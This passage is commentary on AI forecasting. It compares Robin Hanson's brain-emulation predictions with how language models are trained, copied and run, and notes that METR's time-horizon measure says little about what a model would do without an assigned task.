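Hanson's main assumption has held up less well. In 2016 he expected emulations within about a century, and thought that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but language models already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work. His predictions about the effects of cheap emulations remain untested.

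Some of Hanson's reasoning still applies to language models, because it depends on copying and not on human nature. He expected owners to train one em and copy it many times, with most copies existing only for a short task. AI companies do much the same when they train one model and run it separately for each customer's question. Speed has differed from what he expected, since most customers use services that write only about 15 times as fast as people speak.

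Ems and language models differ most in their motives. An em would want what the person it was copied from wanted, but a language model learns from human writing and then from further training, so nobody can infer its aims from a person's life. Clemmensen's complaint about unsupported assumptions is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts about today's AI than it was for Hanson's book.

Yudkowsky's kind of forecast still works for many tasks. One example is METR's time horizon, which people can use without foreseeing any of the steps a model will take. But METR chose the tasks and decided what would count as success. We can't infer from a 27-hour horizon what a model would do with 27 hours if nobody had given it a task.
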